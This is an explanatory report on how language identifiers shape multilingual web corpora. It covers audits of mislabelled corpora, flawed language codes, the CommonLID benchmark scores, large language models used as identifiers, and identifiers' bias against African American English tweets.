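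An audit can find this kind of loss. If the sample is representative, about 190,000 of the sentences labelled Shona were in other languages. The Kinyarwanda ones were in mC4, but nobody looking for Kinyarwanda would have found them by their label. The published codes don't record which language each wrong line was in, so we can't tell how many were in Kinyarwanda. Because the sample had only about 100 lines, the share of wrong-language text in the Shona corpus could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 68%.

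African languages did badly across the five corpora, although mC4's results for them varied a good deal:

| mC4 corpus | Correct | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Hausa | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Sesotho | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Igbo | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Zulu | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Shona | 37% | 58% | 5% |

The Igbo and Sesotho corpora have almost the same share of correct text, but their errors differ. Raters found a lot of non-linguistic text in the Igbo sample but no other languages, whereas the Sesotho sample included text in other languages. Adding a label for a neighbouring language might therefore improve the Sesotho corpus, but it would not help the Igbo one.

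Large corpora could have the same problem. mC4 has 7.8 million sentences labelled as Marathi, but half of the Marathi sample was in the wrong language. The labels for romanised text (Latin-script writing in languages that normally use another script) were even less accurate, and more than half of the Bulgarian, Japanese and Chinese samples of this kind was in other languages. The sample labelled as romanised Japanese included English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, so even languages with plenty of text lost some of it to wrong labels.

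### Wrong language codes

Sometimes a corpus gives the wrong code to a language that the identifier recognised. The standard code for Tosk Albanian is *als*, but OSCAR's *als* corpus contains Alemannic, the group of German dialects that includes Swiss German. The Alemannic Wikipedia uses *als* as its code, and fastText and other tools that copy Wikipedia's codes unchanged repeat the mistake. A researcher who looks for Alemannic under its standard code, *gsw*, will find nothing.

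CCAligned's builders used only two-letter codes, so they had to invent some for languages that have only three-letter ones. Shan, a language of Myanmar with the code *shn*, became *qa*. In all, Kreutzer and colleagues found 83 corpora with nonstandard or incorrect codes, 70 of them in JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Of these, 48 were labeled as sign languages but contained written text in large spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the web pages included videos with sign language interpretation. The data labeled as Zambian Sign Language paired English sentences with copies of themselves.

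Another 59 codes overlapped with broader ones in the same collection. OSCAR, for example, has separate corpora for Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, but the code for Arabic also covers Egyptian Arabic. The general corpus could therefore contain Egyptian Arabic text that a count of the Egyptian corpus would miss.

### Consequences for research and translation

A long list of languages can make a corpus look more useful than it is. CCAligned lists 73,022 sentence pairs in English and Fula, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. In a sample of 100 pairs, none was correct and 92 weren't language at all. Kreutzer and colleagues call this "representation washing". Researchers may think that a language now has data and work on others instead. If a model trained on such data does badly, they may also conclude that the language is too hard. Cleaning the corpus afterwards is difficult.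 When Kreutzer and colleagues tried it with a language identifier, they also discarded much of the correct text.

"Quality at a Glance" tested whether corpus quality affects translation, using a model covering 124 languages that its developers had trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. For 21 languages, it compared the model's scores on human-translated test sentences with the audit results, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two lists put the languages in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Translation scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with corpus size, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of correct sentences.

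This suggests that good text matters more than text in general, but the evidence is limited. For translation out of English, the correlation with quality was only 0.32, which could easily be chance with so few languages. The quality scores also count both mistranslations and identification errors, so the result doesn't show how much the identification errors contributed.

### Later audits of single languages

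Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, used the same codes to audit corpora of Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker rated 100 examples from each corpus. In HPLT 3.0, 12% were usable Lombard, and most of the noise was text in other languages, including the neighbouring Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. In the parallel corpus NLLB, which nominally contains more than 8.7 million Lombard-English pairs, 99% of the sample was unusable.

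In CulturaX, by contrast, none of the examples was in the wrong language, but 93% were boilerplate, nearly all from bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and railway stations. Kreutzer and colleagues' definition counts boilerplate as correct, so CulturaX would have scored 100% under it. If the samples are representative, about 340 of CulturaX's 4,793 entries (7%) are usable, compared with about 190,000 of HPLT's 1.6 million (12%). HPLT would then have hundreds of times more usable Lombard text, despite having far more identification errors.

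Lombard has no standard spelling, and conventions differ between the east and west of the region. Signoroni and Rychlý found very little text in Eastern spelling outside CulturaX's bot-written pages. In Glot500, the monolingual corpus with the largest share of usable text, a classifier labelled only 13% of the valid examples as Eastern. This imbalance could arise because an identifier trained mostly on Western text missed Eastern pages, or because fewer people write Eastern Lombard online. These explanations cannot be distinguished by auditing the finished corpora.

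The errors can be much rarer for a larger language. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model look for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. In each run, the model could read up to 300 documents and use search and counting tools. It then wrote rules to flag suspect documents. To test the rules, a native speaker judged a mix of flagged and randomly chosen documents without knowing which were which.

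Two of the seven rules concerned Czech, Slovak's closest large relative. One targeted Czech documents labelled as Slovak and matched 0.12% of the corpus, or about 32,000 documents. The speaker judged 9 of the 17 sampled to be defective. The other targeted documents that mixed Czech and Slovak and matched 0.17%, or about 44,000. The speaker judged 17 of the 21 sampled to be defective. A document counted as defective if it was in another language, mixed languages or was junk, so these figures don't measure language errors alone. We also don't know how much Czech the rules missed.

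Šuppa and colleagues released a tool that turns their rules into a list of documents to delete. This suits a purely Slovak corpus, but it would also remove genuine writing by people who code-switch between Slovak and another language. Corpus builders therefore have to decide whether to keep the mixed-language documents that an audit finds.

### Bibles and Wikipedia in FineWeb2

Penedo and colleagues also used their lists of typical words to estimate contamination for every language in FineWeb2. For roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents in the corpus contained none of the listed words. After they filtered those corpora, a manual audit of three lower-resource languages showed precision gains of almost 30% for some of them.

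Even after filtering, many corpora contained a narrow range of text. Penedo and colleagues inspected data in more than 500 languages by hand, then counted the web domains across the finished dataset, which has 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of these, about 70%, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

One reason they give is that many languages have little else online. The other is that the clean text available to train GlotLID was often only a Bible translation. An identifier trained on scripture will probably recognise other scripture more easily than a football forum, where the vocabulary and spelling are different. GlotLID's errors would then tilt the corpus towards religious text, even if people mostly use the language online for other things.

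It is unclear how strongly GlotLID is biased toward Bible text. If a language's only web pages are Bible chapters, a perfect identifier would produce the same corpus. To measure the bias, researchers would have to find pages of ordinary writing in the language by other means and count how many GlotLID recognised.

### What a clean corpus can leave out

OSCAR had the highest share of correct text in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit. Caswell and colleagues had earlier checked OSCAR's 30 smallest language corpora and found a median precision of about 89%, but the median corpus had fewer than 40 sentences. Three of the ten lines in the Haitian Creole corpus were in Haitian Creole, and none of the 42 lines in the Somali corpus were in Somali.

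Comparing OSCAR with mC4 gives some idea of what is missing. The table shows the number of sentences in each corpus multiplied by the share that raters judged correct. These estimates are rough because each share comes from about 100 lines or fewer.

| Language | Correct in OSCAR | Estimated correct sentences | Correct in mC4 | Estimated correct sentences | mC4 compared with OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
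| Yoruba | 98% | 63 | 85% | 39,000 | 620 times |
| Sundanese | 99% | 670 | 60% | 167,000 | 250 times |
| Javanese | 97% | 2,300 | 53% | 307,000 | 130 times |
| West Frisian | 97% | 66,000 | 57% | 627,000 | 10 times |
| Afrikaans | 100% | 517,000 | 76% | 1.6 million | 3 times |

OSCAR is cleaner and smaller than mC4 in every row. Some of the difference is unrelated to identifiers, because OSCAR comes from one Common Crawl snapshot and mC4 from 71, and the sampled lines in OSCAR were two to three times longer for most of these languages. But those factors should affect Afrikaans and Yoruba to a similar degree, so they can't easily explain a threefold gap for Afrikaans and a 620-fold gap for Yoruba. The most likely explanation is that OSCAR's identifier missed a much larger share of the Yoruba, in line with the low recall that Caswell and colleagues expected of it. Growth in the amount of Yoruba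 online, or different page filters, could account for part of the gap.

OSCAR's three genuine lines of Haitian Creole did not reflect how much of the language was on the web. CCAligned has about 558,000 Haitian Creole-English pairs, and raters judged 56% of a sample to be correct, although two-thirds of those were boilerplate. Both corpora's builders used fastText, but OSCAR's ran it on single lines, while CCAligned's ran it on whole documents and also looked for language codes in web addresses. These differences may help explain why CCAligned has more Haitian Creole, as may its use of 68 snapshots.

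Comparisons like these can show that a corpus is missing text, but not how much. The text in mC4 had also passed a language identifier, so any Yoruba text that both identifiers rejected is missing from both columns.

### Missing languages

Manual audits can't cover a language that has no corpus. One way to find these missing languages is to compare the languages in a corpus with those that people have found online without a language identifier. The best-known search of this kind, An Crúbadán, gathers text in under-resourced languages. By 2020, according to Caswell and colleagues, it had found at least small amounts of web text in about 2,000 languages.

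| Collection | Identifier | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| mC4 | CLD3 | 101 |
| OSCAR | fastText | 166 |
| CCNet | fastText | 174 |
| FineWeb2 | GlotLID | 1,868 language-script combinations |
| An Crúbadán | none | about 2,000 |

Even if An Crúbadán included every language in mC4, about 1,900 of the languages it found had no corpus in mC4. OSCAR and CCNet left out more than 1,800.

FineWeb2's total is much closer to An Crúbadán's, but the two are not directly comparable. FineWeb2 counts a language twice if people write it in two scripts, and its list of languages may not match An Crúbadán's. Of its 1,868 language-script combinations, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, and only 203 have at least 10,000.

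Counting languages also understates the problem for varieties without their own codes, such as African American English. A larger label set would not recover all the missing text. Caswell and colleagues cite internal Google research suggesting that the web has some text in thousands of languages, but they note that some languages' text may exist only in PDFs. Other text is inside images or uses old fonts that computers read as the wrong characters, and many new internet users write their language mainly in chat messages and on social media.

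## Tests of language identifiers on labelled text

Researchers can measure an identifier's recall by running it on texts whose language they already know and comparing its labels with the correct ones. The comparison shows both missed texts and false positives. Labelled texts that resemble the web are hard to find, since most test sets are professional translations with tidy spelling and complete sentences. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than 80 people label lines from web pages.

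### Building CommonLID

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three identifiers, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID, to pick out likely pages in each language, because an annotator given random web pages could read for months without finding one in a rare language. The pages came from two Common Crawl snapshots from 2024 and 2025, with up to 1,000 per language for each identifier in each snapshot, or up to 6,000 per language in all. Up to 4,000 more per language came from MADLAD-400, an older web corpus built with a different kind of identifier. Half of those came from the part of the corpus that its builders considered noisy.

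Most annotators were language-technology researchers. *CommonLID* (2026), Common Crawl's announcement of the test set, mentions hackathons with Masakhane and SEACrowd, which organise language-technology research in Africa and Southeast Asia. Anyone who annotated at least 100 pages could become an author of the paper. Annotators chose a language, read pages that the identifiers had picked out for it, and highlighted the lines that were actually in that language. If a line mixed languages, they chose the dominant one. Many languages had only one annotator, so the researchers could not check how often two speakers of those languages would agree.

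CommonLID has 373,230 lines in 109 varieties, with an average length of 215.5 characters. Uzbek has 43,189 lines, while Polish, Irish, Acehnese and Ancient Greek have one each. Four French-based creoles, from Réunion, Saint Lucia, French Guiana and Guadeloupe, have 1,139 lines between them. Nigerian Pidgin has only two lines of about 20 characters each, which is too little text for a meaningful score. All English has the same label, so the results don't show how well identifiers handle African American English.

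### An English filter that removed other languages

Many lines labelled as other languages were actually English. To remove them, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an older identifier, langid.py, and deleted short lines if it labelled them English and longer lines if it gave English a probability above 0.7. This threshold is close to the 0.65 minimum for English pages in FineWeb and Dolma 3.

The filter misclassified so much genuine text as English that the researchers exempted five languages from it: Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic. Shared vocabulary can explain the errors in Pidgin, but it hardly explains those in Shona and Southern Sotho, which are Bantu languages, or in the two Celtic languages. In those four, the identifier probably defaulted to English because the text had few features it was trained to recognize.

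The researchers noticed these errors because speakers had already labelled the lines. Someone building a Shona corpus from unlabelled pages would have lost the text without knowing it. The paper doesn't say how many lines the filter wrongly removed before the exemptions. The filter still applied to about a hundred other varieties, so CommonLID may be missing some of the lines in those varieties that look most like English. That would make it an easier test than real web text.

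### Scores for eight identifiers

The table compares macro-averaged F1 scores (0 to 100) on CommonLID and FLORES+. FLORES+ consists of 997 sentences from wiki articles, which professionals translated into 222 varieties. "Covered" means the average includes only languages the identifier has a label for.

| Identifier | FLORES+, covered | CommonLID, covered | CommonLID, all 109 | CommonLID varieties covered |
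|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 68 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 76 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 70 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 55 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 23 |

The fastText model here is newer than lid.176 and covers 218 languages. AfroLID specialises in African languages, so its average over all 109 varieties is very low. An identifier scores zero on any language it doesn't cover, so its CommonLID average over all 109 varieties equals its average over the varieties it covers multiplied by the share it covers. For GlotLID, this is 68.6 × 96/109 = 60.4.

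GlotLID's covered score is 27.9 points lower on CommonLID than on FLORES+. Messy web text probably accounts for some of the gap, but the tests also differ in how much text they have per language. CommonLID has only one line of Polish. If an identifier labels that line correctly but also labels 0.01% of the other lines as Polish, it produces 37 false positives, so its precision is 1 out of 38, or 2.6%, and its F1 is about 5%. On FLORES+, the same error rate would produce 22 false positives alongside 997 correct lines, and an F1 of about 99%.

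A macro-average gives Polish and Uzbek equal weight, and 31 of the 109 varieties have fewer than 100 lines. The low scores on CommonLID are therefore partly due to rarity, which lowers precision. Rarity has the same effect on the web, but because of it, a fall in F1 doesn't measure how much text an identifier missed.

Informal writing alone doesn't explain the gap either. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested the identifiers on 300 social media posts per language, and GlotLID scored 85.8 on the 62 languages it covered. However, they left out languages with fewer than 300 posts, so this test favoured larger languages.

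In one error the announcement cites, an identifier labelled an English reference to an article about Nigerian state names as Dagbani. In another, a French blogger's greeting in alternating capital and lowercase letters got the label "non-linguistic", so a pipeline that discards noise would have deleted it.

*CHALIS* tested unusual spelling more systematically by altering ordinary sentences with a program. When the program rewrote Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Macedonian in Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all had an F1 of zero. CLD3 did better on Russian (0.76) and Bulgarian (0.68). Removing accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese had less effect, and most scores stayed above 0.80. Real users romanise their languages less consistently than a program does, so these figures don't measure how much romanised text pipelines lose.

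### Why clean tests overstate accuracy

Several identifiers have been tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. PyFranc, trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, scores 95.9 on a test made from those translations, compared with 80.4 on FLORES+ and 61.3 on CommonLID. GlotLID, whose training text for most rare languages came mainly from the Bible, scores 93.0 on Bible verses in 927 languages. Often no other text exists to test it on. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently measure accuracy meaningfully for the rarest languages.

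To protect CommonLID from ending up in training data too, its builders ask users to accept conditions before downloading it.

Averages over covered languages also look better because they leave out the languages an identifier can't recognise. But the identifier still labels text in those languages as languages it supports, which creates false positives. On the Bible test, which has more than 1,000 varieties, fastText scores only 43.8 on the 79 it covers, less than half its FLORES+ score. The low score is consistent with such false positives, but they are probably not the only cause, because biblical language may also differ from fastText's training text.

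The averages can also hide false positives. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* gives an example with two lines in English, one in German and two in French. The identifier labels one of the French lines as Spanish and the rest correctly. Average precision over English, German and French is 100%, because every line given one of those labels is in that language. Including Spanish, which has a precision of 0%, would lower the average to 75%. The paper uses the first method, which leaves out labels for languages that aren't in the test set.

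### When a narrower identifier works better

CLD2 has the highest covered score on CommonLID, 79.3, even though its labels played no part in choosing the pages. Unlike GlotLID and OpenLID, it was trained on web pages, and it can return "unknown" instead of a language. It also covers only 158 languages, compared with GlotLID's 1,800 or so, which leaves fewer possible wrong labels. In tests on an Apple M4 Pro chip, CLD2 processed 43,735 lines a second and GlotLID 3,127. At those speeds, a billion lines would take CLD2 about six hours and GlotLID almost four days.

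CLD2 could be a better choice than GlotLID for a corpus of languages that CLD2 supports, but each identifier's average over the languages it covers includes different languages. On the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, with all the test sets combined, GlotLID scores 91.6 and CLD2 scores 84.7. Those test sets include the Bible and FLORES+, where GlotLID is strongest, so a corpus builder would do best to test both on web text in the languages they want. CLD2 cannot identify languages outside its list.

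A small test suggests that the choice of identifier can greatly affect how much Somali text is recognised. For *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a Somali speaker labelled 200 texts, 40 each in Somali, English, Arabic, French and Swahili. FastText's lid.176 recognised three of the 40 Somali texts, while GlotLID recognised 29 and assigned the other 11 to Fulfulde, Oromo, Kinyarwanda, Wolof and Bambara. Langdetect, the oldest of the three, had the highest F1 for Somali, although its lead over GlotLID could easily be due to chance.

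Langdetect has no labels for the languages that GlotLID wrongly chose, so it couldn't make the same mistakes. The missing labels would be a weakness on a real crawl, because langdetect would have to give Oromo text some other label, possibly Somali. Even allowing for the small sample, lid.176's recall for texts like these is unlikely to be much above 20%.

Narrow classifiers can also separate very closely related varieties. Common Crawl (2026) mentions one that distinguished 11 varieties of Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, with about 90.6% accuracy. But such a classifier needs text that someone has already recognised as Nahuatl.

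### Texts with more than one correct label

Each line is scored against a single correct label, but CommonLID's annotators sometimes chose different labels for the same line. One of the authors checked these lines by hand and removed obvious mistakes, such as English lines labelled as other languages. Some of the remaining lines had two different labels for Arabic.

The code for Arabic (*ara*) also covers Egyptian Arabic (*arz*), so an Egyptian sentence can correctly have either label, and the researchers kept one copy of such lines under each. An identifier that gives both copies the same label will be marked right on one and wrong on the other, however well it recognises Egyptian Arabic. Annotators had the same difficulty with Malay and Indonesian. A few other lines mixed languages with none dominant, and the researchers also kept these in the test under several labels.

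The problem also affects lines with one label. CommonLID has 44,057 lines of Arabic under seven codes, including 16,306 under *ara* and 26,152 under *arb*, the code for Standard Arabic. The scoring software converts an identifier's answer *ar* into *ara*, which counts as wrong if the annotator chose *arb*. Nine broad codes, including those for Chinese and Swahili, appear in the test alongside narrower codes that they include. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion can miss labels that should match, but don't estimate the effect.

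Some of the errors on CommonLID would therefore matter for an Egyptian Arabic corpus but not for one meant to include all kinds of Arabic.

In April 2026, GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, announced CommonLingua, an identifier for 334 languages that it developed with the French company Pleias. GSMA claims that CommonLingua has an F1 of 0.79 on CommonLID, more than ten points ahead of leading identifiers under comparable conditions. Comparing this score directly with GlotLID's 60.4 requires knowing that both tests treated overlapping labels the same way.

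The table shows how often each identifier chose each language for the sentences in *CHALIS* that are valid in two languages. Native speakers or advanced students of both languages had judged these sentences correct.

| Identifier | Czech / Slovak | Portuguese / Galician | Spanish / Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 38% / 62% | 85% / 15% | 76% / 15% |
| OpenLID | 91% / 9% | 68% / 31% | 72% / 1% |
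| GlotLID | 83% / 17% | 97% / 2% | 81% / 12% |
| CLD3 | 71% / 21% | 50% / 47% | 55% / 34% |

The only errors among these choices are those where an identifier picked a third language, which make up the rest of each total. But a Galician corpus built with GlotLID would include almost none of the sentences that are also valid Portuguese. Identifiers usually choose the larger language, though fastText's preference for Slovak is an exception.

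### Large language models as identifiers

Large language models can identify languages when prompted, without special training. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared four OpenAI models with GlotLID on about 15,000 lines drawn from all their test sets. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 scores.

| Model | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 widely supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
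| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 43.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 almost matches GlotLID on the widely supported languages but is 24 points behind on African ones. Researchers found a similar weakness in 2024 when they tried ChatGPT on 670 languages. It often misidentified African languages, invented answers or refused to reply, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026).

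GlotLID's real lead is probably smaller than in this comparison, because much of the test text for rare languages comes from the Bible, as does much of GlotLID's training text. Scores for single languages would also be very uncertain, since there are only about 11 lines per language in the largest group. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better. GSMA says that even frontier models are roughly 30 points less accurate on African languages than on major ones, but it doesn't name the models in its announcement.

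The GPT models also need orders of magnitude more computing than GlotLID, which is an obstacle for a pipeline that may have to label billions of pages. A language model might be more practical for rechecking a small set of doubtful pages, though the scores on African languages suggest that it would often be wrong about the languages that most need checking.

### Text missing from the test

CommonLID probably overstates recall, because existing identifiers chose its pages. If none of them recognises a certain kind of Yoruba page, annotators will hardly ever see one, and no identifier will lose points for missing it. Let *s* be the share of a language's web text that the selection could reach, *r₁* an identifier's recall on that text, and *r₂* its recall on the rest. Then:

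true recall = *s* × *r₁* + (1 − *s*) × *r₂*

Suppose the selection could reach 60% of the Yoruba on the web, and an identifier recognises 90% of that part and none of the rest. The test would report 90% recall, but the true figure would be 54%. For the three identifiers that chose the pages, *r₂* should be close to zero, because the rest is largely text that they failed to recognise. An outside identifier such as CLD2 might find some of it. Nobody knows *s* for any language in CommonLID.

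The missing text is unlikely to be a random sample. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that the identifiers favour text whose subjects and styles resemble their training data. At the hackathons, some speakers had few pages to annotate because the identifiers had found so little in their languages.

One way round the problem is to collect text from speakers instead of searching for it. Common Voice (2025), Mozilla's project for collecting speech recordings, has released 19 million sentences in more than 300 languages for training and testing identifiers. Each language has its own project, so the sentences can be labelled without an identifier. But they are prompts for people to read aloud and transcripts of speech, which contain few of the menus, misspellings and half-finished lines found on web pages.

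## Comparisons across dialects and regions of English

Test sets like CommonLID, which put all English under one label, cannot show whose English an identifier misses. To find out, researchers run the same identifier on English text from two groups of writers and compare the shares it labels English. If all the text is English, each share is the identifier's recall for that group before any confidence threshold is applied. Suitable text is hard to find because almost nobody labels their own writing with a dialect.

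### Finding African American English on Twitter

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) matched tweets from 2013 with US coordinates to census block groups, areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. They took the census percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in each area and averaged them over all of a user's tweets. After they removed retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

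Location alone is a poor guide to dialect. Not all African Americans speak AAE, some of its speakers are not African American, and many people use it in some messages and not in others. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that learns how often each word occurs in four categories, one for each census group, and assigns every word of every tweet to one of them. Leaving out two small smoothing terms, the probability that a word *w* belongs to category *k* is proportional to:

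*f(w, k)* × (*n(k)* + 10 × *d(k)*) / (*n* + 10)

Here *f(w, k)* is the share of category *k*'s words that are *w*, *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n(k)* is how many of those the model has assigned to *k*, and *d(k)* is the group's share of residents where the author tweets.

The constant 10 gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten extra words. Suppose an author tweets from areas that are 70% Black and 20% white, and the model has assigned four words of a five-word tweet to the white category. For the fifth word, the second factor is 7/14 for the Black category and 6/14 for the white one. These are almost equal, so the choice depends mainly on how frequent the word is in each category. The neighbourhood has a lot of influence in short tweets and less in longer ones.

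The categories matched what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as frequent in the African American category as in the others, and *sholl* ("sure") was about 1,800 times more frequent. Habitual *be* was 12 times as common in tweets by users whose words came mostly from that category as in the corresponding white sample. Even so, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, were reluctant to call such tweets AAE because the model measures only a link between words and places, so they called them "AA-aligned" and compared them with "white-aligned" tweets.

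### English tweets labelled as other languages

Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py, an older language identifier, on 830,000 AA-aligned and 7.3 million white-aligned tweets. It labelled 13.2% of the AA-aligned tweets and 7.6% of the white-aligned tweets as non-English. They then read 300 of the tweets that either langid.py or Twitter's own system had not labelled English, and found only three that were clearly in another language.

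Twitter's identifier sometimes returned no language. If only wrong languages count as errors, it missed 8.4% of AA-aligned tweets and 5.9% of white-aligned ones. If missing labels count too, the figures rise to 24.4% and 17.6%, and the gap grows from 2.5 to 6.8 percentage points. A pipeline that collects English would discard a tweet with no label, just as it would discard one that scored below a threshold.

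AA-aligned tweets are also shorter on average, which could by itself explain a higher error rate. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore sorted tweets into four groups by word count and drew 2,500 AA-aligned and 2,500 white-aligned tweets from each group. They tested langid.py, two commercial services from IBM and Microsoft, and Twitter's labels. The table gives the percentage of tweets not labelled English, with AA-aligned tweets first and white-aligned second.

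| Words in the tweet | langid.py | IBM Watson | Microsoft Azure | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 32.0 / 29.2 | 37.2 / 22.1 | 12.4 / 5.8 | 46.0 / 26.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 15.4 / 8.4 | 8.1 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 0.4 | 12.5 / 8.5 |
| 11 to 15 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 3.6 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 4.3 / 4.0 |
| More than 15 | 3.8 / 0.2 | 2.0 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 4.9 |

AA-aligned tweets had the higher error rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so length does not account for the whole gap. One of those 15 differences, in Twitter's labels for tweets of 11 to 15 words, could easily be due to chance. In the remaining comparison, Twitter's labels for the longest tweets had a higher error rate on white-aligned English.

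Comparing tweets with the same number of words may not completely remove the effect of length. Abbreviated spellings such as *dwn* and *dnt* are more frequent in the African American category, and tweets with many of them contain fewer letter sequences than tweets of the same word count in standard spelling. The effect on someone collecting tweets is the same whether the grammar or the abbreviations caused the error.

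The errors were most common in tweets of five words or fewer, which were also the largest group of AA-aligned messages, at 41.7%. In Blodgett and O'Connor's example, an analyst collects opinions from tweets that Twitter has labelled English. Among the shortest tweets, African American opinions would appear 27% less often than they should, relative to white ones (1 − 54.0/73.7).

### Two tweets labelled Danish

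The 2017 study includes the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" In AAE, *finna* means "about to", and *den* is "then" spelled as many speakers pronounce it. Langid.py labelled the tweet Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. It gave the same label, with the same confidence, to a tweet that begins "he woke af smart af educated af" and uses *af*, an internet abbreviation for emphasis, seven times.

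This is probably because *af* and *den* are also among the most common words in Danish. Each repetition of *af* adds evidence for Danish, much as each "essay" added evidence for Oromo in the Google crawl.

Because confidence scores add up to 1, English must have scored less than 0.001 on both tweets. FineWeb would still exclude them even if its threshold were lowered from 0.65 to 0.01.

Other identifiers might have given lower confidence scores. Langid.py treats each letter sequence as independent evidence, which tends to push its scores towards 0 or 1, so it may be wrong more than once in a thousand times when it reports 99.9% confidence. Blodgett and O'Connor chose these tweets as illustrations and did not report how many errors had such high confidence.

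### Adding a dialect model to the identifier

Blodgett and colleagues noticed that tweets whose words fit the African American, Hispanic or white categories were almost always in English. The "Asian" category behaved differently, because the model had put words from foreign languages there. They used this to build a second check on langid.py, with three steps:

1. If langid.py labels the tweet English, accept the label.
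2. If it chooses another language, use the demographic model to estimate how much of the tweet comes from each of the four categories. This time the model ignores the author's location.
3. If the African American, Hispanic and white shares add up to at least 0.9, change the label to English. Otherwise, keep langid.py's label.

The tweet about the phone could pass this test no matter how high a confidence score langid.py gave to Danish, because the second check uses the words and not the score.

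They tested the combination on 2.2 million tweets from 2014 that the model had not seen. Recall rose from 80.1% to 99.5% on strongly AA-aligned tweets and from 96.8% to 99.9% on strongly white-aligned tweets, which narrowed the gap from 16.7 points to 0.4. In samples of 200 tweets from each group and from the whole set, every tweet that the annotators could judge was correctly labelled English.

The near-disappearance of the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same demographic model to select the test tweets and to correct their labels. A tweet counted as strongly AA-aligned if the model gave that category more than 0.8, and a non-English label was changed to English if three categories together reached 0.9. Few tweets could meet the first condition and fail the second. The researchers also assumed that every tweet in the two groups was English, so these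 recall figures are estimates.

Across all 2.2 million tweets, which were not selected by dialect, the combination raised the share labelled English from 88.0% to 93.4%. Since nearly all the changed labels were right, langid.py had been missing at least one English tweet in twenty. The method would be hard to transfer to web pages or other dialects because it relies on geographic coordinates and on detailed census data about a group closely associated with the dialect.

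### Income, country and training text

Similar errors affect other groups of English speakers. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey, reports that Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), who looked at English in particular, found that identifiers trained without attention to dialect tend to do worst on language from the poorest social groups. They attributed this to training text containing the least from these groups. Their example was health monitoring, where researchers who track illness through social media posts would undercount it among people whose posts an identifier discards. A later survey, *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), adds that Jurgens and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce the disparity.

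If a shortage of training text is the cause, adding text from the neglected groups should raise recall for them even at the same threshold. It would also help with wrong labels assigned with high confidence, like the two Danish ones. Because this explanation is about the training text, it should apply to web pages as well as social media.

### Websites by region

The largest comparison of web pages comes from Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for websites with an "about" page, on which people or organisations describe themselves. They found 10.3 million such sites and took one other page at random from each. They used the "about" page to identify who ran the site and where, and tested the filters on the other page.

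A program found place names on the "about" pages of websites and assigned a country to 6.5 million sites, choosing the one that came up most often on each page. In a hand-checked sample of 200 pages, about 79% of the sites with a country were based in or came from the one mentioned most. Some of the rest were probably companies that list the places they ship to.

The researchers scored the random pages with four identifiers and removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth for each. CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages the same score that removing exactly a tenth was impossible. The table compares the resulting cutoffs with those used for real corpora.

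| Identifier | Cutoff in real corpora | Cutoff in the test | Pages removed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.5 (CCNet), 0.65 (RefinedWeb) | 0.68 | 10% |
| CLD2 | 0.5 (the Pile) | 0.99 | 5.2% |
| CLD3 | 0.7 (mC4) | 0.98 | 10% |
| langdetect | 0.99 (C4) | 1.0 | 8.7% |

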